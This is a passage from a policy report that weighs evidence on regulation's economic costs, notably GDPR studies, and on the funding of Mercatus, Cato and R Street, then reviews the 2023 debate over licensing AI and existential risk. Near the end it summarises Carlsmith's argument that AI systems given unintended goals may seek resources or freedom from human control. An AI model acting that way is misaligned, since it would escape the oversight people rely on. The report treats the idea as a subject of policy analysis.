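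In that simulation, the American economy was about 25 percent larger in 2012 than it actually was, a difference of roughly $4 trillion, or $13,000 a person. By that estimate, regulation had slowed growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year. Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth* notes that President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers highlighted the estimate in 2017. The America First Policy Institute's *Fiscal & Regulatory Analysis* was still using it in October 2025 to project losses up to 2035.

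The 25 percent is the gap between the real economy and a hypothetical one. It depends on the model describing growth correctly and on the rules having caused the changes in investment. Agencies often write rules after an industry has got into trouble, as they did with banking, and the trouble itself may reduce investment. Small differences in the estimated annual drag on growth also compound over 32 years. A drag of 0.2 points a year instead of 0.8 would have made the economy only about 6 or 7 percent smaller. The model measures output, which mostly leaves out cleaner air and longer lives, so a rule that saves many lives at moderate cost can look like a pure loss.

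The approach does have one advantage. It can capture the combined effect of many rules, which adding up official cost estimates for each rule would miss. Goldschlag and Tabarrok compare rules to pebbles thrown into a stream, where no single pebble matters but enough of them make a dam.

### The same data and falling business creation

Goldschlag and Tabarrok used RegData to test whether federal regulation caused a long decline in new American businesses. New establishments fell from 13.7 percent of all establishments in 1980 to 11.7 percent just before the 2008 recession. If regulation were the cause, start-ups should have declined most in the industries whose rules grew fastest.

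Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok compared 75 industries between 1999 and 2013 and found that business creation had fallen in lightly and heavily regulated industries alike. The result held when they allowed for delays of up to two years, counted rules on an industry's suppliers and customers, and checked whether errors in RegData were hiding an effect. Tabarrok holds a chair at Mercatus, so the finding is hard to dismiss as the work of an opponent. Because the method compares industries with one another, it can't detect a burden that falls on all of them equally.

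Two other economists, James Bailey and Diana Thomas, had used RegData a year earlier and found that 10 percent more regulation was associated with 0.5 percent fewer new firms. In the Mercatus paper *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020) traced the disagreement to how each pair measured entry. Bailey and Thomas used percentage changes in the number of new firms, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok used new establishments as a share of existing ones. If that share falls from 4 to 2 percent in one industry and from 10 to 8 percent in another, the first has lost half its start-ups and the second a fifth, but Goldschlag and Tabarrok's method treats both as equal declines of two percentage points.

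When Chambers and colleagues let the effect of regulation vary across industries and years, they found that more regulation did go with a lower start-up rate. But this version assumes that Bailey and Thomas's model is correct, so it does not independently confirm their finding.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bailey and Thomas's estimated effect is small and falls within Goldschlag and Tabarrok's margin of error. In Goldschlag and Tabarrok's data, the average industry's score grew by about 3.3 percent a year. If it had grown at that pace from 1980 to 2007, Bailey and Thomas's estimate would imply a drop of less than 5 percent in new firms, while the start-up rate actually fell by about 15 percent. By either estimate, federal regulation explains little of the decline.

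None of this directly tests the $4 trillion figure, because rules could discourage investment by established firms without deterring new ones. But if regulation had cost the economy a quarter of its output by suppressing innovation, one would expect clearer signs of it in business creation.

### Venture investment after the GDPR

The GDPR is a better test than a word count because it is one law that took effect on a known date, May 25, 2018. Companies must have a legal basis, often consent, for using personal data. They must also keep records, report breaches, answer requests to delete data and, in some cases, appoint a data protection officer. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Researchers have few wholly unaffected digital businesses to use as a comparison, because the law also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

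The best-known study, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), compared start-up funding deals in Europe and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, it found that, relative to the United States, the number of European deals fell 17.6 percent and the money per deal fell 39.6 percent.

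The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, concluded from this in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) that European investment had fallen by more than half. Combining the two drops gives that figure, since 82.4 percent as many deals, each worth 60.4 percent as much, come to just under half the money. But both drops were relative to deals elsewhere. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reports that European deals stayed roughly flat while those elsewhere grew. The working paper's own estimate of the fall in total funding was also much smaller, at about 15 percent ($3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million per week, country and type of technology).

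In the published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the same three economists added a comparison with the rest of the world and extended the data to cover 2014 to 2019. The effect was strongest for companies that were new, depended on data or sold to consumers. It was much weaker between 2016, when the law passed, and 2018, when it took effect. Both patterns suggest that the GDPR was at least part of the cause.

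The study's main weakness is its use of the United States as the comparison group. If an investor moves a dollar from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses one dollar but the gap between the regions widens by two, so the study can overstate Europe's loss. An American boom would also widen the gap, even if the GDPR had no effect.

A newer study by an overlapping team, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), addresses part of this problem by comparing industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States. This removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally, such as a general American boom. In the data-heavy industries, the study found a 19.2 percent relative decline in European deals that had American investors and no EU ones. American investors also led fewer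 deals in those industries. This is better evidence that the law mattered, but it concerns one kind of deal and does not show how much total funding Europe lost.

### Apps that disappeared

The most dramatic figures come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time GDPR took effect, and 47.2 percent fewer new apps arrived. Using a model of consumer demand, the researchers estimated that the loss of new apps would eventually cut the benefit people get from apps by 32 percent.

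The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of total usage. The 32 percent comes almost entirely from apps that nobody launched, which makes it an estimate of the unseen losses Thierer describes. Janßen and colleagues reasoned that developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a fall in launches means fewer successes as well as fewer failures. Their data mostly support this, since the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as launches overall.

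But they admit that they had no real control group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. Either the GDPR affected developers worldwide about equally, or something else was causing apps to leave.

In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), computer scientists Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns proposed instead that apps disappeared because Google was clearing old and low-quality ones out of its store. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in late March 2018, two months before the law took effect, which looks more like a purge by Google than thousands of separate decisions by developers. The number of apps in Apple's store barely changed that spring.

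Janßen and colleagues report that new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which a purge by Google cannot explain. But Apple had begun to reject apps built from commercial templates in 2017, so the drop there may have had other causes too. In Google's store, 29.7 percent of the apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location, left within one quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of those that asked for none. The GDPR probably drove out some apps and deterred others, but the estimates are best read as upper limits, and the one for departures is especially doubtful.

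### What the GDPR cost ordinary firms

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) studied software, services and manufacturing companies, using records from a large cloud-computing provider for 2015 to 2021. They compared firms that operate only within the EU with similar American firms in the same industries. Two years after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data than the American ones and did 15 percent less computing.

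They then worked out how much more expensive data would have to become to make firms behave this way, and what that would add to total costs. These are the results from their February 2026 revision:

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

The figures in the second column are so small because firms spend much more on computing than on storing data, and even more on wages and equipment. Even so, the total is about €18.1 billion a year across the EU firms in these industries. The cost of data rose less for larger firms, which supports the libertarian claim that regulation burdens small companies most.

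Demirer and colleagues made the most careful of the cost estimates, but it excludes multinationals, one-time spending on lawyers and new systems, and products that firms never made. It covers only costs that rise with the use of data. Industry surveys put the full cost of compliance far higher, from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones, though these surveys rely on companies' own reports of their spending.

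### Market concentration

Several researchers have found that the GDPR helped the largest technology companies, at least briefly. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers. They tended to drop the smaller ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and the suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

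The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising. The timing makes the law the most likely cause of the first drop, but its effect in the following months is less certain. Other parts of the internet changed little. Ran Zhuo and colleagues found no short-term effect on networks' agreements to exchange traffic.

### Why the benefits are harder to count

Janßen and colleagues found some benefits from the GDPR. The share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission fell from about half before the law to about 44 percent afterward. The share was already falling, though, and after accounting for that trend, they could link a drop of only about 2 percentage points to the law.

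Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that collects data from online travel sites. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the company could observe 12.5 percent fewer consumers, apparently because many people used their new right to refuse tracking. Advertisers valued the remaining consumers more highly, partly because the company could track them for longer, which offset some of the sites' losses.

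Such gains are hard to price. Apps are mostly free, and their users often don't know what data they hand over, so their choices are weak evidence of how much they value privacy. Thierer complains that nobody sees the products that regulation prevents. The harms it prevents also go unseen, because news outlets report data thefts but not the thefts avoided when a company has deleted its old records.

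Demirer and colleagues found that firms stored a quarter less data, and treated this as a response to higher costs. But one of the law's aims was to stop companies from keeping personal data they didn't need, so the reduction can be both a cost and a benefit. The study cannot separate data that would have helped firms improve their products from data that would only have been exposed in a breach.

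### From privacy law to AI rules

ICLE argues that the compliance costs of AI rules, like those of privacy laws, keep small firms out of a market because small firms have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork. It also cites a projection that differing state privacy laws would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years if all fifty states passed their own. The GDPR studies support ICLE's argument better than this projection does, since they measured what companies and investors did.

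These findings apply best to AI laws that resemble the GDPR. As Jiménez Hernández notes in slides on the cloud study, the GDPR has no minimum size threshold and affects more than 20 million firms. A law on hiring software could work similarly if it covered every vendor and employer. The résumé-ranking company from earlier in the report would then have to pay for audits and records regardless of how many customers it had, and investors might well prefer a start-up in another industry.

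California's SB 53, by contrast, reserves its main duties for developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company has few or no duties under it. The finding that small firms bear the heaviest burden therefore doesn't apply, and an exemption like this could even help them compete. Indirect costs are still possible. A large developer might raise its prices or delay a model that smaller companies build on, and a company close to the threshold might have a reason to stay below it.

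The GDPR studies also provide little evidence on whether such a law would slow the large developers. The cloud study excluded multinationals, and the others mostly covered start-ups and small apps. The large developers can afford to write a safety plan, but a rule that delayed the release of a new model would cost them much more, and a study of privacy compliance cannot measure the cost of such a delay.

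## Who funds Mercatus, Cato and R Street

The industrialist Charles Koch helped to build Cato and Mercatus, and Amazon and Google now give money to both and to R Street. Critics often say that the three institutes oppose AI regulation because Koch and technology companies pay for their work. But companies supply only a small share of the money where the figures are public, and the law lets most large donors stay anonymous.

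### Charles Koch and the fight over Cato

Koch founded Cato with the libertarian activist Edward Crane and the economist Murray Rothbard. It opened in San Francisco in 1977. The Cato Institute's latest tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), gives its origin as Kansas in 1974 because Cato took over the charter of a foundation named after Koch.

Unusually for a charity, Cato had shareholders, who elected its board. By 2011 they were Charles Koch, his brother David, Crane, and the economist William Niskanen. When Niskanen died that October, the Kochs argued that his shares could not simply pass to his widow. Without those shares, the brothers would have held two-thirds of the remainder. They sued in March 2012. Cato's chairman, Robert Levy, said that David Koch had asked Cato for "intellectual ammunition" for the brothers' campaign group, Americans for Prosperity.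 Charles Koch denied attempting a takeover or acting for a political party.

The two sides settled in June 2012. They abolished the shares and let the board choose its own members. Crane, Cato's longtime president, retired, and John Allison, a former bank chief executive whom both sides accepted, replaced him. Cato had resisted its most important founding donor and kept its independence.

### Mercatus and George Mason University

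Koch's connection to Mercatus lasted longer. Its founder, Richard Fink, later became a senior executive at Koch Industries. ProPublica's *Mercatus Center Inc* lists Charles Koch on the board until 2019. Fink was still a director in 2024, as was Brian Hooks, who runs Koch's philanthropic network. Another director was Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests heavily in AI and opposes much AI regulation.

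In 2018 George Mason University released old agreements under which donors had paid for professors connected with Mercatus. Some let the donor name two of the five members of the committee that chose the professor and gave the donor a similar role in reviewing the professor's performance. The university kept the final decision, but its president, Ángel Cabrera, admitted that the agreements fell short of his standards for academic independence. A critic on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2018) concluded that a professor's chances of funding had depended partly on the political implications of their research.

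Mercatus's largest recorded funder is the George Mason University Foundation, a separate charity that accepts gifts for the university. Students sued for its records, but in 2019 Virginia's supreme court held that the state's public-records law did not cover the foundation.

### R Street's break with Heartland

R Street grew out of a donor dispute at the Heartland Institute. In May 2012 Heartland put up a billboard in Chicago that likened people who believed in global warming to Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". State Farm and other companies withdrew their support. Eli Lehrer, who ran Heartland's insurance work, started R Street on June 1, the date given in the institute's *About R Street*.

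The new institute later supported a carbon tax, which most free-market groups opposed. In a dispute with AEA, a rival energy group, it replied that its donors' identity was "no more material" to the debate than that of AEA's donors, according to InfluenceWatch.

### Budgets and known sources

Cato is by far the largest of the three. Its revenue includes $13.2 million of investment income, so the table gives shares of its contributions only. These shares are calculated from the Cato Institute's *Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results*. The latest breakdown for Mercatus is old and comes from CHISE's *Mercatus Center*. R Street's revenue figure comes from Impala's *R Street Institute*, and Cause IQ lists some of its donors.

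| Institute | Latest revenue found | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| Cato | $69.2 million (year to March 2026) | Individuals 86 percent, foundations 10 percent, companies 3 percent |
| Mercatus | $39.3 million (year to August 2024) | In 2011: foundations 58 percent, individuals 40 percent, businesses 2 percent |
| R Street | $15.1 million (2024) | Includes grants from the Knight, Tides and Hewlett foundations |

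Mercatus's revenue rose from $11.7 million in 2011 to a peak of $71.9 million in 2020, when it hosted Fast Grants, a program that funded Covid-19 research.

R Street's foundation donors would surprise its critics. They include Tides, which mostly funds progressive causes. The Hewlett Foundation awarded R Street a two-year grant of $1.25 million for general expenses in 2024 (Hewlett Foundation, *R Street Institute*). The Carnegie Corporation made another general grant in 2025, which it describes almost entirely in terms of R Street's work on elections (Carnegie Corporation, *R Street Institute*). These donors may have little interest in R Street's views on AI, but general grants help fund the whole institute, including its work on AI.

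### What donors can keep secret

American charities must publish an annual tax return, Form 990, which shows their income, spending and best-paid staff. They can generally remove donors' names from the public copy. A charity with broad public support can also limit the donor list it sends to the tax authorities to people who gave at least 2 percent of the year's contributions, which was about $1.1 million for Cato last year.

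Libertarians defend this secrecy because people who support unpopular causes may face harassment. The Supreme Court accepted a version of the argument in 2021, when it stopped California from routinely collecting charities' donor lists. The case came from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, another group in the Koch network. The argument is strong for a private citizen, but weaker for a corporation that pays for research on laws it would have to obey. Brookings (2026), a large Washington think tank, makes that distinction by refusing anonymity to companies while considering it for individuals. The Niskanen Center's *Funding Sources* (2026) lists everyone who gives $10,000 or more, apart from those who ask to stay anonymous. (Former Cato staff founded the center and named it after the man whose shares started the 2012 fight.)

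Outsiders can sometimes trace a gift through the donor's own filings, because private foundations and trade associations must report the grants they make. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, used such filings to show that the technology trade association NetChoice had supplied more than three-quarters of Patriot Voices' 2024 income. Patriot Voices opposed a bill on children's online safety.

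Grants from a donor-advised fund can't be traced to the donor this way. The donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go. The sponsor legally owns the money, so the grant appears in public records under the sponsor's name. In 2024, for example, Mercatus received $6.2 million from Vanguard Charitable, one such sponsor, and public records don't show whose account it came from.

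Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc*, a compilation of grant filings, shows how much of Mercatus's money arrives this way. It appears to count each grant from the university's foundation twice. Counted once, the grants the foundation passed on from 2021 to 2024 total about $105 million, and Vanguard Charitable gave another $34.5 million. Together they make up about three-quarters of the $182 million in contributions that Mercatus reported for those years. Some of the original donors may be foundations that reported their gifts elsewhere, but individuals and companies did not have to report theirs.

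To show that it has broad public support, Cato must add up whatever each donor gave beyond 2 percent of its total support over five years, or about $6 million. Its filing puts the excess at $47.9 million, so one or more donors above that threshold gave at least $53.9 million in total, nearly a fifth of all contributions. Large donors' share could be even higher, because this calculation leaves out gifts made through donor-advised funds.

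### Gifts from technology companies

Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* lists Cato, Mercatus and R Street among the organizations that received at least $10,000 from the company's public policy office that year. All three also appear in Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, a list of the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its U.S. policy team. Meta's *Political Engagement* names Cato, Mercatus and the George Mason University Foundation among groups the company worked with in 2025. It does not name R Street or specify which of the groups received money.

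None of these lists gives the size of the gifts, but technology companies can't have given Cato more than $1.93 million in the latest year, the total its accounts report from companies of every kind. That was less than 3 percent of its revenue. By comparison, Brookings reported between $500,000 and $999,999 from Amazon and an amount in the same range from Google's charitable arm. Cato's corporate total excludes any gifts technology executives made with their own money, since they count as individuals.

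Amazon says that it may disagree with a group it supports, but believes that its support "will help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests". Critics on the left and right object to such funding. The Tech Oversight Project's *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023) counted nearly 600 groups that Amazon supported in 2022, and accused many of promoting the company's positions while appearing independent. The American Principles Project (2021), a socially conservative group, accused technology companies of trying to co-opt the Republican Party by giving millions to center-right think tanks.

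But Amazon and Google also fund the Center for American Progress and Public Knowledge, which often want stricter technology regulation, so the companies are probably not simply buying conclusions. They may be paying for access and goodwill, or hoping for a little less criticism. Their lists of funded groups also include some cited earlier in this report, such as the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the American Action Forum and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. When these groups agree with Mercatus, Cato and R Street, the agreement is therefore not evidence from sources with wholly separate funding.

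### Does the money explain the arguments?

Cato and R Street both deny that donors direct their research. The Cato Institute's *Funding Sources* rules out contract research and government money, and adds that Cato takes no official positions, so its scholars speak for themselves. R Street Institute's *Impact Report 2025* acknowledges that no research organization is "entirely free from outside influence" but describes procedures that leave the research agenda to its scholars. Such rules can stop a donor from ordering a paper, but they are less likely to stop an analyst from avoiding subjects that would upset a donor.

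Critics who blame funding for the institutes' positions may mean that donors pay for particular conclusions. If so, an analyst's views should change when the donors or their interests change. Thierer's views hardly changed when he left Mercatus for R Street. But the two institutes had similar donors, so this is weaker evidence against the claim than if he had kept his views after moving to an institute whose donors opposed them.

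A better test is whether the institutes oppose the companies that fund them. Thierer opposed licensing advanced AI in 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft supported it, and R Street has advised AI companies to reject a proposed bargain over preemption. Both cases show that the institutes do more than repeat what the largest AI companies want. But they are weak evidence that the institutes will oppose their donors, because Google preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, so opposing a licensing agency did not mean opposing every corporate donor. Cato's objections to making app stores check users' ages are weak evidence for the same reason, since Meta wants that law but it would apply to Google, which runs an app store.

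Mercatus researchers also criticized the subsidies, worth billions to Amazon, that cities offered the company for a second headquarters in 2018. Their opposition followed from free-market principles. If Amazon was already a donor, this is the clearest case of the institutes putting those principles ahead of a donor's interests.

Donor pressure can still affect other institutes. In 2017 New America, a think tank that Google funded, dismissed Barry Lynn, a critic of monopolies, after his team praised a European fine against the company. His Open Markets Institute told Canadian legislators that Google's influence was to blame, according to openparliament.ca. New America denied this and said he had failed to work openly with colleagues. Few outsiders can settle such a dispute, and nobody can count the critical papers that analysts decided not to write out of caution.

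There is stronger evidence that donors choose people who already agree with them. The George Mason agreements gave donors a formal role in choosing professors. Tracie Sharp, head of the State Policy Network, a national association of free-market think tanks, told its members that grants are "driven by donor intent", according to SourceWatch's *R Street Institute*. A donor who picks a convinced libertarian doesn't need to tell him what to write. The scholar can be sincere and still hold a job that would have gone to someone else if the donor had held different views.

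Money also makes a sincere view more influential. R Street takes credit for the idea of an AI moratorium, and its staff testified to Congress about preemption four times in 2025. An unpaid blogger with the same opinion would not have had a government affairs team to arrange meetings. Funding helps explain why legislators hear these arguments so often, but it doesn't affect whether licensing would delay useful products. Funding matters more when readers must take a claim on trust, as with the Facebook-funded estimate of AI's benefits that Mercatus cited in 2016.

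### The money behind AI safety

Opponents of AI regulation make the same charge against groups that warn of existential risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the 2024 paper on AI technopanic with Thierer, has argued that wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, spent about half a billion dollars building a network of these groups. Much of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through the foundation then called Open Philanthropy.

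AI safety groups may well have more money for work on AI than Mercatus, Cato and R Street. The three institutes together took in about $124 million in their latest filings, but that also paid for work on taxes, immigration, criminal justice and many other subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* report $45.2 million in contributions, more than Mercatus's whole revenue in its latest filing and three times R Street's. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* gives 2024 revenue of $13.6 million for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and campaigns much less than the Future of Life Institute. Companies also have their own resources, and Amazon spent $17.7 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on AI and many other subjects.

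Defenders of the safety groups reply, fairly, that the groups' donors mostly do not stand to profit from regulation. But Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, which could gain if rules burdened its rivals more. Philanthropists can also choose researchers who share their fears, as Koch could with economists who shared his distrust of government.

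The two sets of donors overlap a little. Grantable lists $183,868 from the Effective Ventures Foundation, one of effective altruism's main charities, to Mercatus in 2021.

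## Licensing and existential risk: the arguments since 2023

The debate over AI law was mostly about bias, privacy and jobs until spring 2023, when it turned to human extinction. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centers. On May 16 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports. Microsoft published a licensing plan nine days later.

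Microsoft's president set out the company's plan in *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), proposing licenses for both developers and data centers. A developer would need a license to build or release a "highly capable" model. The developer would also have to notify the licensing agency before a large training run, look for dangerous abilities, let outside experts test the model before release, and monitor it afterward. Data center operators would need a separate license to run such models, and in sensitive cases would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

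The plan left ordinary products mostly to existing law. The résumé-ranking vendor discussed earlier would need no license, but the company that trained the underlying model might. Smith wanted to base the licensing threshold on computing power at first and soon switch to a model's capabilities, because he expected better algorithms to make the computing threshold obsolete.

### Thierer's argument in steps

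In June 2023 R Street published the fullest libertarian answer to the fear of extinction. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, aimed mainly at proposals for global control, since he had finished writing before OpenAI and Microsoft made theirs, according to the Technology Liberation Front. He and Neil Chilson dealt with licensing that same month in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. Together the two works make this argument:

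1. Governments will not stop developing AI while their rivals might continue, so nobody can enforce a pause.
2. A world authority strong enough to enforce one would need dangerous powers of surveillance.
3. A licensing agency would tend to protect the leading companies from competition.
4. Blocking new technology is itself a risk, because people lose inventions that would have protected them from other dangers.
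5. Governments should therefore keep permissionless innovation as the default, and manage the worst dangers through existing law, soft law, narrow export controls and constant contact with one another.

None of these steps concerns how likely AI is to kill everyone. The first four could all be true even if the danger were high, and the problem would then be very hard to solve. Thierer discusses two "key AI existential risks", the difficulty of controlling computing power and the threat of mass surveillance, but both are objections to regulation. His longest example of a dangerous technology is killer robots, for which he had already accepted some precaution in 2022.

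He cites the main argument about losing control of AI only in a footnote. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who set it out in 2021, argues that companies will have strong reasons to build systems that make and carry out plans. If training gives such a system goals that its developers did not intend, it may seek money, computing power or freedom from human control, because these are useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six steps, ending in a permanent loss of human control, and multiplied them to get about a 5 percent chance of that outcome by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The numbers are guesses, but evidence can raise or lower the estimate for each step.

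### Can anyone enforce a pause?

Thierer's evidence comes mostly from weapons treaties. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons program. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to join the 1997 treaty against landmines. Since 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have left that treaty because they fear Russia, which is the behavior he would predict.

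Arms control has a better record with nuclear weapons. By Thierer's own figures, the world had more than 63,000 of them in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 by the early 2020s. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Thierer replies that treaties may deserve only part of the credit, because bombs are expensive and need rare materials, and that software has no such limits.

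That reply understates what it takes to train a frontier model. Thierer cites a 2016 article for the claim that people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. Much AI research can be done that way, but Smith says the machine Microsoft built in Iowa for OpenAI's models has more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the equipment needed to print the most advanced chips. Smith therefore calls data centers "an effective control point". A frontier training run is probably easier to find than a germ-weapons laboratory, which can fit inside an ordinary building.

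American limits on chip sales have slowed Chinese laboratories but not stopped them. Thierer expected such controls to leak as other sellers appeared, and some banned chips have reached China through smugglers. Models are also much harder to control after training, since anyone who obtains the weights can copy them across a border in hours. Rival governments could probably check whether each side was keeping to a pause on the largest training runs, but Thierer's pessimism about whether they would agree to one is reasonable.

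### The danger of surveillance

On surveillance, Thierer mainly criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2019 that some future invention might let a small group destroy civilization. Bostrom listed five possible defenses, from restricting dangerous information to worldwide surveillance that could stop an attack in progress. Thierer doubts that any global body could persuade every country to accept the surveillance. He argues that officials would have to watch scientists constantly, because the same work can lead to a weapon or a medical device, and that some scientists would abandon useful research. He also quotes a warning that global totalitarianism is itself an existential risk.

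This is a good argument against monitoring everyone, but Microsoft's plan would have monitored a few companies and their largest customers. The danger Thierer describes would grow if training came to need much less computing power. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 160 in four years. To keep control of such models, regulators would have to inspect smaller and smaller facilities. Licensing the largest data centers can therefore provide time to study a dangerous ability or prepare defenses against it, but it cannot keep the ability rare forever without the intrusive policing that Thierer fears.

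### Would licensing protect the leaders?

Thierer and Chilson argue that every regulator tends toward "capture", coming to serve the companies it oversees. Companies that help write the first rules can make them expensive for rivals to follow. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) similarly argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of government approval more easily than a start-up can. The GDPR studies give this some support.

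A high threshold addresses part of the objection, because a start-up that trains nothing near the frontier would not need a license. It doesn't help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, which are the competitors the leaders have most reason to fear. Developers of open models have a further problem, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

Altman's later conduct doesn't fit the theory of capture well. In May 2025, when OpenAI faced far more competition than in 2023, he told the Senate that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). If licensing mainly protected OpenAI, he had more reason to want it in 2025 than in 2023. He may have meant his original warning and later changed his mind, or he may have asked for licenses when Congress seemed keen on regulation and dropped the idea when Congress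 lost interest. Either way, his support in 2023 is weak evidence about whom a license would help.

Thierer and Chilson also ask what a new agency would be expert in. The risks of AI in transport have little in common with its risks in music, and existing agencies know those industries. An agency for all uses of AI would in effect regulate the whole economy. The argument works well against a general "FDA for Algorithms". It is less persuasive for dangers that come from the model itself and don't belong to any one industry, such as an ability to help design a virus or break into computers.

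Markus Anderljung and colleagues, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, pointed out in 2023 that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. But AI is difficult to license. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that regulators would struggle to define the product, that nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, and that several companies may share responsibility for one system. Customers can also retrain a model or give it new tools after approval, whereas a drug stays the same. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing could overcome some of these problems. Until testing improves, an agency might unknowingly approve a dangerous model or delay a safe one.

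### The cost of waiting

Chilson returned to the subject in Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, after a Trump adviser compared approval for AI models to approval for drugs. His example is the heart drug propranolol. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after Europeans could buy it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. He cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it could cause many more.

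But a delay is temporary, unlike extinction. About 62 million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people die each year. Suppose that delaying AI by a year caused that many deaths, which is far more than anyone could reasonably expect. The delay would still save more of the people now alive than it killed if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the delay caused one million deaths, a cut of about 0.012 percentage points would be enough.

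Thierer adds that AI could protect humanity from other existential risks. Natural risks seem too small to justify much hurry in developing AI. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated from the long survival of our species that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. Human-made risks such as engineered pandemics are probably larger, but AI could increase them as well as reduce them.

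All these calculations assume that waiting reduces the risk. It might, if researchers used the time to learn how to control the models, but it could increase the risk if careful companies stopped and reckless ones took the lead. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on whether rivals would also wait.

### Tyler Cowen's case for going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen, who leads the Mercatus Center, reached a similar conclusion by arguing that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do (Cowen 2023). He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He thought people who argue about the subject at length talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that hold a society together.

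Scott Alexander answered in his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that being completely uncertain about a situation is no reason to think it will be fine. Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility", but someone who cannot predict anything has no basis for calling it distant. Even if each scenario is unlikely, the total risk may not be small. If there were fifty independent routes to disaster, each with a 0.2 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10 percent. Cowen could fairly reply that there are also many routes to a good outcome, and that nobody has shown there are fifty to a bad one.

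Cowen's better argument is that nobody can choose to keep the world as it is. American dominance was already under strain, he wrote, and other countries would develop AI if the United States stopped. He saw no prospect of international cooperation and did not want China to lead. This is a good reason to compare a pause with what would happen without one, but governments can slow the most dangerous work while letting the rest continue. Cowen supported research on making AI follow human intentions and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant program at Mercatus.

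### Science fiction and failed predictions

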